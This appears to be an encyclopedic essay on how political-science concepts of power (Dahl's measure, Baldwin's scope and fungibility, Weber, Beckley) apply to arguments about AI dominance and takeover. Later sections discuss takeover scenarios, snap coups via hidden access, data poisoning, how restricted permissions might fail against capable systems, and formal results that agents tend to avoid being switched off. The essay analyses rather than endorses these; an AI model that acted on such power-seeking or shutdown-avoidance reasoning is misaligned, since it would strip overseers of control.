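# Concepts of power from political science in arguments about AI dominance

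## What is being claimed when someone says an AI could dominate the world?

AI dominance is the prospect of advanced artificial intelligence, or whoever controls it, gaining power over the rest of the world that nobody could check. AI safety researchers, national security analysts and the heads of AI companies have argued over how likely this is. Most of the argument concerns what future AI systems will be able to do, and much less concerns what power is, even though the conclusion is a claim about power and political scientists have disagreed about what the word means since the 1950s.

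The arguments usually start from superintelligence, which means AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. Most of them now describe what might follow using a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied in 2014, *decisive strategic advantage*. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are great enough to let it achieve complete world domination. The definition doesn't specify the means, so weapons, money and skill at persuasion all count if together they are enough. What is enough also changes over time. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI system that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would not have had a decisive strategic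 advantage.

Bostrom's companion term is *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes an agency that could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers tyrannies, but also a democratic world republic, or a moral code that enough people followed and enforced on the rest with nobody in charge. For Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

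One party can have a decisive strategic advantage without creating a singleton, which is an arrangement that covers the whole world. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one, but it did not use the bomb to set up a world government.

Many of the arguments concern *AI agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs, sending messages or spending money, without a person directing each step. An agent is *misaligned* when it pursues goals other than those its operators intend. *AI takeover* means that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Misalignment alone is not enough for takeover. For example, a scheduling assistant that favours short meetings over useful ones is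 misaligned but threatens nobody.

### Who would hold the power

People who say that "AI" could dominate the world do not all have the same ruler in mind. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sorted expert opinion into three camps, and two of them expect someone or something to dominate. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence, typically a state, to become able to disable its opponents' defences at little cost and then to maintain an order that no one could challenge. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humans to lose control of superintelligence altogether. Some of them picture a single system that cooperates until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. Others picture a great many systems, to which people hand over economic, political and social functions bit by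 bit. (The remaining camp expects AI to replace human workers on a large scale while states and markets carry on much as before.)

People who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction largely agree about what it could do. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, they disagree about whether its operators will find a way to keep it under control in time. The first group expects the system to put a government in charge of the world, while the second expects it to take charge itself. Evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable therefore cannot settle which group is right.

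Even if humans keep control of the AI, saying that "the state" or "the company" would dominate may be too imprecise. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The scientists who designed the bomb answered to the military, which answered to the government, which answered to American voters. Building the bomb gave neither the workers nor the scientists a say over its use. With superintelligence, this chain of command might fail. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system subverts the political or military authority above them; an engineer who had planted a hidden means of access could be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a risk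 alongside AI takeover. Similarly, if a company built superintelligence first, power could lie with its chief executive, its board, a few staff with access to the system, or a government able to nationalise the firm, so the claim that "the company" would dominate doesn't specify who would hold power.

### Power to and power over

Steven Lukes, a political theorist at New York University, wrote one of the best-known modern books on power, *Power: A Radical View* (1974). In a preface to its republication, carried by Circus Bazaar (2025), he begins with the most minimal sense of power, the capacity of some source to produce effects of some kind, as in horse power or brain power. Discussions of social life need a narrower sense, and they mostly use two expressions.

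*Power-to* is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not anyone else is affected. A woman who can mend her own roof has power to keep the rain out without her neighbours doing anything. *Power-over* is an actor's ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A landlord who gets a tenant to give up his dog by threatening not to renew the lease has power over the tenant.

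Power-to (the ability to do things) and power-over (control over what others do) can each exist with very little of the other. An AI system that could design a new vaccine in an afternoon would have remarkable power-to, but it would have no power over anyone until someone's conduct came to depend on it. Most of what researchers measure in AI systems, such as how hard a problem they can solve or how long a task they can finish, is power-to. "World domination" sounds like power-over, so an argument that infers it from these measurements also has to explain how superior resources would lead to control over outcomes.

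Some arguments may not need to get from power-to to power-over. Amadori and colleagues report a scenario in which a superintelligence covers the surface of the earth with datacentres and energy plants. If a system could build all that by itself, it would not need anyone to obey it. The people in its way would lose everything, quite possibly their lives, without ever having obeyed it. This catastrophe would come about through power-to, and calling it "domination" stretches the word.

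### Measuring power over someone

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that an actor in a social relationship can carry out its own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that chance. Most later definitions respond to his. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), kept the idea of a chance and defined it so that it could, in principle, be calculated.

Dahl, who taught political science at Yale, began with a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do keep to the right, and nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who waves the same traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers. Hence Dahl's definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. To say how much power, he compared two probabilities:

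M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the probability that B does x if A acts, and p2 is the probability that B does x if A does not act. M stands for *Macht*, German for "power". Dahl gave the example of a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M is at most 1, which happens when B always does x if A acts and never does otherwise. M can also be negative, as when a father tells his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and this causes the son to go swimming instead.

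Dahl required that A's action come before B's response and that there be some connection between them. His measure, M, does not depend on what A intends, so it is convenient for AI systems because one can apply it without first deciding whether a system wants anything.

Suppose that a nine-member city council consults an AI system on its budget. Without the system's recommendation, a certain measure would pass with probability 0.2. With the recommendation, it passes with probability 0.7. A is the AI system, B is the council as a body, x is passing the measure, and

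M = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Out of a hundred measures of this kind, about 20 would pass without the system's recommendation and about 70 pass with it. The recommendation therefore accounts for about 50 of them, which is a lot of power for an adviser.

Now suppose that the council already liked the measure and would have passed it with probability 0.9, and that the recommendation makes it certain. Then

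M = 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The system's power over the council has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but anyone who counted accepted recommendations would report that its standing had risen, because the acceptance rate went from 70 to 100 per cent. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) discusses a proposal that an account of who has power needs a separate concept of luck, for those who get what they want without trying. Someone who wanted a measure that had a 0.9 chance of being adopted anyway was mostly lucky.

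The tally can mislead even more badly. Dahl described a study that used recorded votes to rank 34 United States senators by their influence from 1946 to 1954. He saw that a senator who had no views of his own, but guessed how the majority would vote and joined it, would rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An AI system that has learned to predict what the council will approve, and recommends that, is also a chameleon, because all its recommendations pass even though M is 0.

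To tell whether an adviser shapes a city council's decisions or only predicts them, one has to know what the council would have done without the advice. A city could get a rough answer by withholding the recommendation on some measures at random and comparing the results. A claim that an AI system will dominate the world also includes a claim about what would happen otherwise, but nobody can run such an experiment on the world, so that part of the claim has to be supported by argument.

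### Can an AI system be the one with power?

Dahl restricted the actors in a power relation to people and groups of people, including offices and governments, so putting an AI system in the place of A goes beyond his use of the formula. He set this limit for the practical reason that studying human beings would be enough work, and the formula still works if A is a machine.

Lukes objects in principle to attributing social power to AI. In the Circus Bazaar preface, he says that we attribute such power to agents, individual or collective, whom we can hold responsible, and not to impersonal structures, machines or algorithms. He declines to predict how AI will change the way we think about power, but remarks that it empowers those with the expertise to use it over those who lack it. He also cites an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and two co-authors that large AI models are a cultural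 and social technology, and that the idea of them becoming autonomous intelligent agents is misconceived.

On this view, the 0.5 in the council case belongs to some person or organisation. If the firm that supplies the system can decide what it recommends, the firm has power over the council and the system is its instrument. That seems right for plenty of software. The view is harder to apply if neither the firm nor anyone else can decide what the system recommends, because the council's votes still swing by 50 points. One must then either count the system as an agent or accept that a large influence on the council is nobody's power. Lukes's objection therefore bears on arguments about AI takeover, which need the system to be an agent, but not on arguments about domination by a company or a state.

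### Why the definition matters

Lukes calls power an *essentially contested* concept, a phrase he takes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. People who use such a concept will always dispute its proper use, because disputing it is part of using it. Lukes thinks that continuing the dispute is sometimes more valuable than either side winning it. By contrast, the political scientist William Riker, in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), compared five formal definitions, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings. He wrote that ambiguity of this kind "has no place in science or philosophy".

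One of Riker's five definitions came from Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, and Martin Shubik, an economist, who were interested in voting bodies. If votes are added one at a time, a voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which that voter's vote completes the majority. Riker imagined three people with equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence one another. Shapley and Shubik's definition gives each person a power of 1/3, while Dahl's gives each zero because none can change what another does.

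The measures disagree in the same way about the council. Nine councillors can line up in 362,880 orders, and each completes the majority of five in 40,320 of them, so each has a power of 1/9. The AI system has no vote and therefore no power by this count, but on Dahl's measure it has 0.5. Weber's definition gives a different answer again, because the councillors are free to ignore the system. If they decided to resist its advice, it could not get the proposal through, so the 0.5 lasts only as long as they are willing to listen.

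Suppose someone forecasts that an AI system will dominate this city's budget within five years. Under Dahl's definition, the forecast could come true even if every councillor were free to switch the system off. Under Weber's, it would be false until the system could prevail over councillors who wanted to stop it. Under Shapley and Shubik's, it would be false until somebody gave the system a vote. A journalist who went by the share of recommendations accepted would report that the forecast had come true even if the system had only recommended what the council would have done anyway. People using these four standards could agree on every fact about the system and the council and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

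The same difficulties apply to forecasts about the world, where the stakes are higher and there is no second world for comparison. Bostrom's "complete world domination" seems closest to Weber, since domination that ended when people objected would hardly be complete. Other arguments describe humans who keep taking good advice until they no longer decide much, which is closer to Dahl's 0.5. An actor can also prevail by controlling which issues reach a decision or by shaping what people want, and a count of votes would miss both. Each of these routes to dominance requires different things to be true of AI systems and of the people who deal with them, so assessing any argument for AI dominance requires identifying the kind of power it relies on.

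## Does having superior resources, intelligence included, mean controlling outcomes?

The usual way to estimate a country's power is to list what it has. Hans Morgenthau, whose textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948) shaped the study of international relations in the United States, named nine sources of a country's power: its population, territory, raw materials, factories, armed forces, the character and morale of its people, and the skill of its diplomats and its government. Kenneth Waltz gave a shorter list in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and insisted that a state's rank depended on its combined score on all the items. This approach treats power as something a state owns. Analysts add up the entries, rank the states, and expect higher-ranked states to get their way more often.

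People who forecast AI dominance often infer who would rule from counts of chips or data centres, or from an intelligence far above the human level.

The rival account starts from Dahl, who defines power by what one actor can get another to do. In *Power and International Relations*, David Baldwin compares power resources to an architect's raw materials. Whether the architect has enough of them depends on whether he plans to build a birdhouse or a cathedral. Baldwin also borrows Jack Nagel's argument that if power is a kind of causation, "X has power" is as incomplete a statement as "X causes".

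A complete claim about an actor's power has to specify its *scope*, the matters on which the actor has power, and its *domain*, the actors over whom it has power. Japan may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse. Russia's domain is smaller than the Soviet Union's was. In the example of the city council that consults an AI system, the scope was the budget, the domain was one council, and Dahl's measure came to 0.5. We can't infer from this how much influence the system would have on zoning or on the next town's council.

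The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that an estimate of A's power over B should also include what it costs A to exert influence and what it costs B to refuse. Baldwin applied this idea to the Vietnam War in his 1971 paper *Inter-nation influence revisited*. He wrote that few people would call the American effort a success if it achieved its aim but caused anarchy at home. North Vietnam might be unable to make the Americans leave, but it could certainly raise the cost of staying, and that was a kind of power over them.

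Baldwin also warned against judging power by whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose one country raises the chance that its neighbour will sign a treaty from 0.1 to 0.9, but the neighbour doesn't sign. Another raises the chance from 0.8 to 0.9 and gets its signature. On Dahl's measure, the first country had eight times as much power as the second, even though it failed. Baldwin thought this error makes military threats look more powerful than they are, because governments mostly use them to deter others from doing things they probably would not have done anyway. Economic sanctions look weak by comparison because governments mostly use them to make others do things they very much do not want to do.

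The two accounts would give much the same answers if one resource could easily substitute for another. *Fungibility* is the ease with which a resource that works on one matter can be used on another. Money is the standard example, since the same euro buys a haircut or a book. Baldwin thinks power resources are not like this. If they were, scope would hardly matter, and adding up the list would be reasonable. The owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack cannot convert some of its deterrent into leadership of the developing world. Resources can even become liabilities. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

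### Vietnam and the paradox of unrealized power

According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, President Lyndon Johnson found it inconceivable that the greatest power in the world could not dispose of some "night-riders in black pajamas". Baldwin quotes the remark in *Power Analysis and World Politics*. He uses the term *paradox of unrealized power* for the general puzzle that countries with more resources repeatedly lose to countries with fewer, and he considers two explanations.

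One explanation is that *conversion*, the process by which resources become control over outcomes, failed. On this account, the Americans had the bombs but lacked the will or skill to use them. The other explanation is that the resources suited a different task, like those of a card player who, in Baldwin's phrase, "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Bombers that can deter an attack on the homeland may be of little use for winning over villagers in a distant country.

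Stefano Guzzini, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies, objects to the explanation that a side with superior resources lost because it used them badly. He argues in *Power analysis* (2010) that this explanation cannot be proven wrong. The analyst can attribute a win to the side's resources and a loss to its failure to use them well, so no outcome could show that the analyst misjudged which side was stronger.

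That seems a fair complaint about explanations invented after the event, though players do sometimes play badly. A prediction made before a war that an army is too disorganised to use its tanks could turn out to be wrong. Waltz's answer to the puzzle was that calling a strong state weak because it could not impose order inside a small one was like calling a pneumatic hammer weak because it is no good for drilling teeth. This is surprisingly close to Baldwin's view, since it concedes that power has a scope. Waltz still ranked states by their power because he cared mainly about what great powers could do to one another.

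Baldwin's account also has a drawback, according to Guzzini. What counts as a resource depends on what the other party wants. A gun, for example, gives no power over a person who wishes to die. The analyst must therefore study the values of everyone involved, then their skill and motivation, and once the estimate includes all this, there may be little left to predict. Analysts might accurately describe a thousand small power relations without anyone being able to say who governs.

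Baldwin asks for less than Guzzini's criticism suggests. This matters because a forecast about AI could not meet a requirement to study the values of people dealing with systems that do not exist yet. Baldwin allows scopes to be as broad as the purpose requires, so "could defeat any coalition of states in a war" and "could get any computer on the internet to run its code" are both scopes. A critic can therefore ask anyone who says that an AI system will dominate the world for a few statements of this sort, and for a reason to think that together they amount to world domination.

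The paradox did not end with Vietnam. Kitchen's *Methods of National Power Analysis*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, is part of a series that starts from the premise that the United States has extraordinary resources on every dimension of power but has struggled to achieve many of its important aims abroad.

### Two fallacies

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political philosopher Peter Morriss treats power as a capacity. He thinks people mistake it either for the thing that gives someone the capacity or for the occasions on which they use it.

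The *vehicle fallacy* equates power with its resources. Morriss illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the power to intoxicate, and measuring the alcohol alone does not show whether a particular drinker will get drunk. The *exercise fallacy* equates power with its use. Whisky in a sealed bottle has the power to intoxicate even though nobody has drunk it.

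Both fallacies appear in arguments about AI. One is to infer a system's power from its test scores, which measure a resource rather than what the system can achieve with it. The other is to conclude that AI has no power because it has never overthrown a government, although power can exist without being used. An actor can also have a lot of power without visibly doing anything, because others adjust in advance. Guzzini notes that politicians who win most of their battles may have avoided the ones they expected to lose, so the record of those battles omits the opponents they feared.

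Keith Dowding, another theorist of power, has defended measuring power by counting resources, which Morriss rejects. He argues that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources relative to what others hold. The power of money, for example, depends on how it is distributed. A million pounds would let someone run a village of subsistence farmers but would buy little at an auction full of billionaires.

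Dowding's reply keeps the list of resources but changes what belongs on it. A system that negotiates better than any human is a huge asset to a company whose rivals have only human negotiators. Once the rivals have the same system, the company may have no advantage left, even though its own system is no worse. The list should therefore include how far the system is ahead of the best one that anyone on the other side can use, rather than how intelligent it is. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage is already comparative, but many of the measurements that people cite as evidence of such an advantage are not.

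### How well do resources predict who wins?

We can partly test the two accounts against the record of wars. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft of 196 wars over two centuries. The side with more military strength and population won 71 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so these resources had some predictive value. But when the weaker side fought differently from the stronger, usually by guerrilla warfare against conventional forces, the weaker side won almost 64 per cent of the time. As Baldwin would expect, resources that predicted the result of one kind of war were a poor guide to another.

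These figures probably understate what resources can do, because a hopelessly outmatched country tends to give in without fighting. Many of the stronger side's easiest successes therefore never become wars, and counting only wars comes close to the exercise fallacy.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, thought the problem was which resources people counted. *The Power of Nations* (2018) distinguishes gross resources, which are everything a country has, from net resources, which are what remains after it feeds, polices and protects its people and keeps its economy running. The standard indicators, gross domestic product and a composite index of population, industry and armed forces, measure gross resources. They make nineteenth-century China look very powerful, though it repeatedly lost to smaller countries.

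For a rough measure of net resources Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per head. If Y is a country's GDP and N its population, this comes to

Y × (Y / N) = Y² / N.

A country of 100 million people with an income of $5,000 each has a GDP of $500 billion, while a country of 20 million with $20,000 each has a GDP of $400 billion. Beckley's measure divides the square of GDP by population. It rates the smaller country more than three times as strong, because 400² / 20 is 8,000 and 500² / 100 is 2,500.

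He then looked at long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other more net: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia before and during the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union. In each, the side with more net resources prevailed. Across a large set of wars and lesser disputes since 1816, his measure also identified the winner more often than either of the gross indicators.

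This result supports measuring power by counting resources, and it partly answers Baldwin, who criticised that approach for ignoring costs, among other things. It does not address scope, because the measure gives each country a single number regardless of what the country is trying to do. In the Vietnam War, that number overwhelmingly favoured the United States, which still lost.

The distinction between gross and net resources applies to AI, even if Beckley's formula does not. "A million copies of an expert-level system" is a gross figure. The net figure would subtract electricity and the copies needed to check other copies' work, guard the data centre or repair what the rest have broken. But software needs no schools or pensions, so an AI workforce might have a larger share of its gross resources to spare than any country has had. Which of these effects would be larger is an empirical question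 that counting copies cannot settle.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Intelligence is the resource that matters most in arguments for AI dominance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides it into six "cognitive superpowers", tasks that would be strategically important to a sufficiently advanced system and at which it would far surpass humans. The last column of the table adds what each task would require besides thinking.

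| Superpower | What Bostrom expects it to yield | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A smarter system | Computing capacity, and further gains that do not become too hard to find |
| Strategizing | Plans for distant goals that survive clever opposition | Good information, and assets that suit the plan |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, changes of policy | What the targets want and whom they trust |
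| Hacking | Stolen computing capacity and money, control of infrastructure | Targets that run on machines it can reach and break into |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance systems, new industries | Laboratories, materials and time for experiments |
| Economic productivity | Money for services, hardware and influence | Customers, and owners who are willing to sell |

Bostrom thinks a system could start with fewer than all six skills. If it was good enough at improving its own intelligence, it could use that skill to acquire the other five. It could then use one skill to make money, another to develop weapons and a third to win allies. In Baldwin's terms, Bostrom's list implies that cognitive skill is fungible across nearly every scope that matters, because a system could exchange it for whatever it needed.

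This argument has some merit. Baldwin himself would rank information among the most fungible resources, along with money, time and a reputation for carrying out threats. Intelligence produces information and can earn money. Unlike a stockpile of tanks, it also helps in choosing which resource to use. But Baldwin adds that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money, and if he is right, the exchanges in the table will be much harder to make than they look.

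Some realists have argued that power becomes more fungible as one has more of it, and one could say the same of intelligence. Baldwin replies that rich people can buy more than poor people because they have more dollars, not because their dollars are more fungible. This reply is awkward for anyone who wants to use it against Bostrom, because a superintelligence might likewise have so much intelligence that it could get what it needed even if intelligence converted very poorly into other resources. Low fungibility means that domination would take a great deal of intelligence. To show that no AI system could have enough, one would need to argue that no amount of intelligence could obtain some of the things the system needs.

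Such an argument would rest on the missing inputs in the last column. Experiments are the clearest example. A brilliant chemist wastes fewer of them than a mediocre one, but to learn how a material behaves after a year under stress, someone has to wait a year or find a way around the question. People are harder to judge, because a system that understood them well enough might always find something they would accept, or it might meet people who had decided not to talk to it.

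The lesson of Vietnam also depends on why the United States lost. If it used its superior resources badly, then a superhuman strategist in the White House might have won, and Bostrom's strategizing superpower is a great advantage. If it lost because bombs could not produce loyalty to the government in Saigon, better planning would have helped mainly by revealing this sooner. The strategist might wisely have stayed out of the war, but that would not have given the United States control over Vietnam.

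### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that superior intelligence would easily translate into control over outcomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy. They distinguish capability, what a system can do in a test, from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They think capability may rise quickly without a matching rise in power, since people and organisations decide what a system has access to. They expect a growing part of human work to consist of supervising AI, using tools such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs.

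Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean power-to, so the gap they point to comes before the one between power-to and power-over. A high score may not lead to any effect on the world, and only some effects on the world are control over other people.

Two of their examples show different reasons for the gap. When electric motors became available, factory owners at first put them where the steam engine had been, and gained little. Large gains came decades later because owners first had to rebuild factories around the motors and retrain everyone in them. The other example is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Hospitals were already using the tool, but it lacked the capability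 that the validation seemed to show.

Software firms could face the factory owners' problem even if AI writes excellent code. Suppose a firm writes three times as much code as before but releases only 50% more products. Each release then takes twice as much code as it used to.

The extra code may not all be waste. Programmers may be polishing products that they would once have shipped rough, and some of the work may reach users later. But releases would also lag in this way if writing code had been only one of several limits on the supply of software. Once code became easier to write, work would pile up at other stages, such as deciding what to build, checking it and getting it approved. Sales would depend on how much new software people want, which programmers don't control.

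Hacking depends much less on other people's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated computer networks. A model that succeeds already has some control, though only over a simulated network.

Skill at hacking can produce outcomes very quickly, because nobody has to rebuild a factory first and no customer has to want the result. But it does so only within a single scope, which is access to machines. The attacker's power to make people do things would then depend on what the machines control and how soon their owners could manage without them.

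### When the AI acts for itself

People worried about AI takeover can reply that the examples of the factories and the software firm involve people using a technology, and that a system acting for itself would not have to retrain staff, persuade a committee or wait for office hours to get an answer.

This reply disposes of a good many delays. Much of what slowed electrification was the time it took owners, engineers and workers to change their habits, and a group of AI agents that ran its own operations could reorganise them by rewriting some instructions. The same goes for the queue between writing code and releasing it, if the agents were willing to release it unchecked. (They might not be. A system with plans of its own has good reason to fear its own mistakes, perhaps more than a company does.)

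Other delays would remain because they come from the people the system deals with. An AI system that published a thousand applications a day would still need somebody to install them. If it offered to buy a power station, the owner could refuse or ask for a permit. Autonomy doesn't solve the sepsis problem either. A system that relied on its own test results could be as wrong about its abilities as the hospitals were, and it might discover the mistake in the middle of an attempt to seize power.

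So the reply works best where an outcome depends on machines, and hacking is the clearest example. That matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because most of the controls they rely on are software, where capability seems to convert into power most quickly. Restricted permissions, for example, hold back a capable system only if it cannot break them. Their distinction between capability and power is sound, but it does not follow that people will be able to keep capable systems from gaining power.

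A defender of their view can answer that safeguards need not depend on outsmarting the system. An operator can keep important controls off the network, require several people to approve a payment, or use other AI systems to watch for intrusions. It is uncertain whether operators will do these things when their competitors don't, and the argument depends on this at least as much as on how intelligent the system is.

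### From national resources to national power

When the supposed ruler is a state, it has to turn resources into control through people and organisations, so the historical evidence applies more directly. In *National Power After AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Daniels and Chang (2021) argue that a major innovation changes which resources count, and they reject the picture of a race won by whoever has the most AI soonest. An innovation adds new entries to Morgenthau's list, as railways and the combustion engine added steel and oil. It also changes how much the old entries matter, as modern navies did by making an ocean much less of a barrier. And it changes what states pursue. Industry, for example, gave them a way to grow rich without conquering farmland.

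They discuss four new resources for AI: data, skilled researchers, computing capacity and organisations adapted to use the technology. The last is the ability to convert the other three into power, and their examples suggest that it can be the scarcest. The United States government owns powerful supercomputers, but many of those in the Department of Energy have specialised designs and security rules that make them awkward for other agencies to use for AI. The US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower put direct pressure on it. Several European monarchies saw Napoleon win with mass armies but did not copy him, because arming the masses threatened the hierarchy the army existed to protect.

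Adopting AI can also create weaknesses. Daniels and Chang describe "data poisoning", in which an enemy tampers with the data a system learns from to change how it behaves. An army that depended on a poisoned system would be better off in battle without it, much as Baldwin's candidate would be better off without the nuclear threat.

Daniels and Chang present their account as early thinking, and their examples illustrate it but don't test it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a more systematic case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which compares three industrial revolutions to explain why some countries gained more from each than others did. Ding argues that the difference came from how widely a country spread general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or computers, which are useful in almost every industry. A common alternative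 explanation is that the winner dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries.

In the late nineteenth century Germany led in much of the new chemical industry, but the American economy pulled ahead. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-made interchangeable parts across many American industries, and to a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put them to use. A century later many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics. It did not, and Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster through the American economy. Three revolutions are a small sample, and these countries differed in more than how fast they spread technology. The Japanese case is still a useful warning, because the experts who got it wrong based their forecasts on the resources that seemed most advanced.

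Ding's argument implies that the country with the best AI model may not gain the most from AI. Hospitals, builders and tax offices would have to learn to use it, and those in a rival country with a slightly worse model but many more competent engineers might learn first. This weakens the claim that a lead at the frontier is enough to produce lasting economic superiority.

Ding's argument applies less to a sudden military advantage. Ding studies growth across whole economies over several decades, and millions of people have to change how they work before a technology shows up in a country's GDP. Only one organisation would need to adopt a weapon that disabled an opponent's defences, and a determined president can force that through, as Eisenhower did with missiles. A government with such a weapon could still lack the engineers to make its economy grow faster than its rival's, in which case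 its power would be overwhelming in the military scope but ordinary in the economic one.

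## What do AI researchers mean when they say an AI would seek power?

States have familiar reasons to seek power, such as fear of their neighbours. An AI system did not evolve from ancestors who fought over territory, and its designers presumably won't ask it to take over the world, so anyone who predicts that it would seek power has to explain why. The usual explanation is that power helps with almost any goal. A system with the goal of proving theorems or curing malaria would do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch it off.

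An agent wants its *final* goals for their own sake and its *instrumental* goals as means to them. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on many of the same instrumental ones, which is called the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, acquiring resources, developing technology, becoming better at thinking and keeping one's final goals as they are. For example, a paperclip-making system has a reason to prevent anybody from reprogramming it to prefer a world without paperclips, because there would then probably be fewer of them.

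Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines power as roughly whatever would help many different agents achieve many different goals in their environment. He thinks power in this sense is useful almost by definition. One can picture it as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one it likes. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for what he fears.

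A hermit has no power by Dahl's definition, because there is nobody whose behavior he could change. He does have power in Carlsmith's sense, and a full woodshed gives him more of it, because he can use firewood to cook food, dry clothes and keep wolves away.

Carlsmith's version of the thesis that AI would seek power covers only systems that make plans, understand how power would help those plans, and already misbehave because something is wrong with their goals. He contrasts them with a misaligned system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies one town while neglecting another. People might die, but the system isn't trying to acquire more computers or stop engineers from overriding it, so they can correct the fault. He is more worried about systems that would resist correction.

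Carlsmith sees a rudimentary example of the thesis in a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of AI agents, in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them, but the agents learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. So an agent can learn to pursue resources that aren't part of its goal. However, one team's gain in hide-and-seek is automatically the other's loss, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't require that.

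### A score for having options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of options into a formal measure. They worked within reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which the system receives numerical rewards and learns to collect more of them. They describe an environment as a set of states, such as positions in a game, with actions that lead from one state to another. In slightly simplified notation, the power of a state s is

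POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives each state s a number, R(s), for how good it is by the standard of one particular goal. V(s) is the largest total reward an agent with that goal could collect starting from s. In this total, a reward one step away is multiplied by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and a reward two steps away by γ², so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

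Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. E is the average over many possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns the total into a reward per step. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 0.5 at every future step adds up to 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1 / 0.9 brings it back to 0.5.

A state's power is how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over the goals it might have. For example, a robot might be at a fork in a corridor, with a one-door lobby on the left and a three-door lobby on the right. Each door leads to a different room, which the robot can never leave. The reward for being in each room is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

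From the left lobby the robot can reach only one room, where the reward averages 0.5. From the right lobby it can choose the best of three rooms. If their rewards are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, it gets 0.9. The chance that all three rewards fall below x is x³, so the average of the best one is the area under 1 − x³ between 0 and 1, which is 0.75. The left lobby therefore has a power of 0.5 and the right lobby 0.75. Each further door adds less, because the best of n rooms averages n / (n + 1). Nine doors would give 0.9, and ninety-nine would give 0.99.

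Imagine a robot that can go left to one room or right to three others. If it is patient, meaning it cares only about where it ends up, it will go right unless the room on the left is the best of the four. It therefore goes right for three-quarters of the goals it might have. If the "room" on the left stands for being switched off, the robot will avoid being switched off for most of those goals, even if it doesn't dislike it, because most of the things it might want are on the right.

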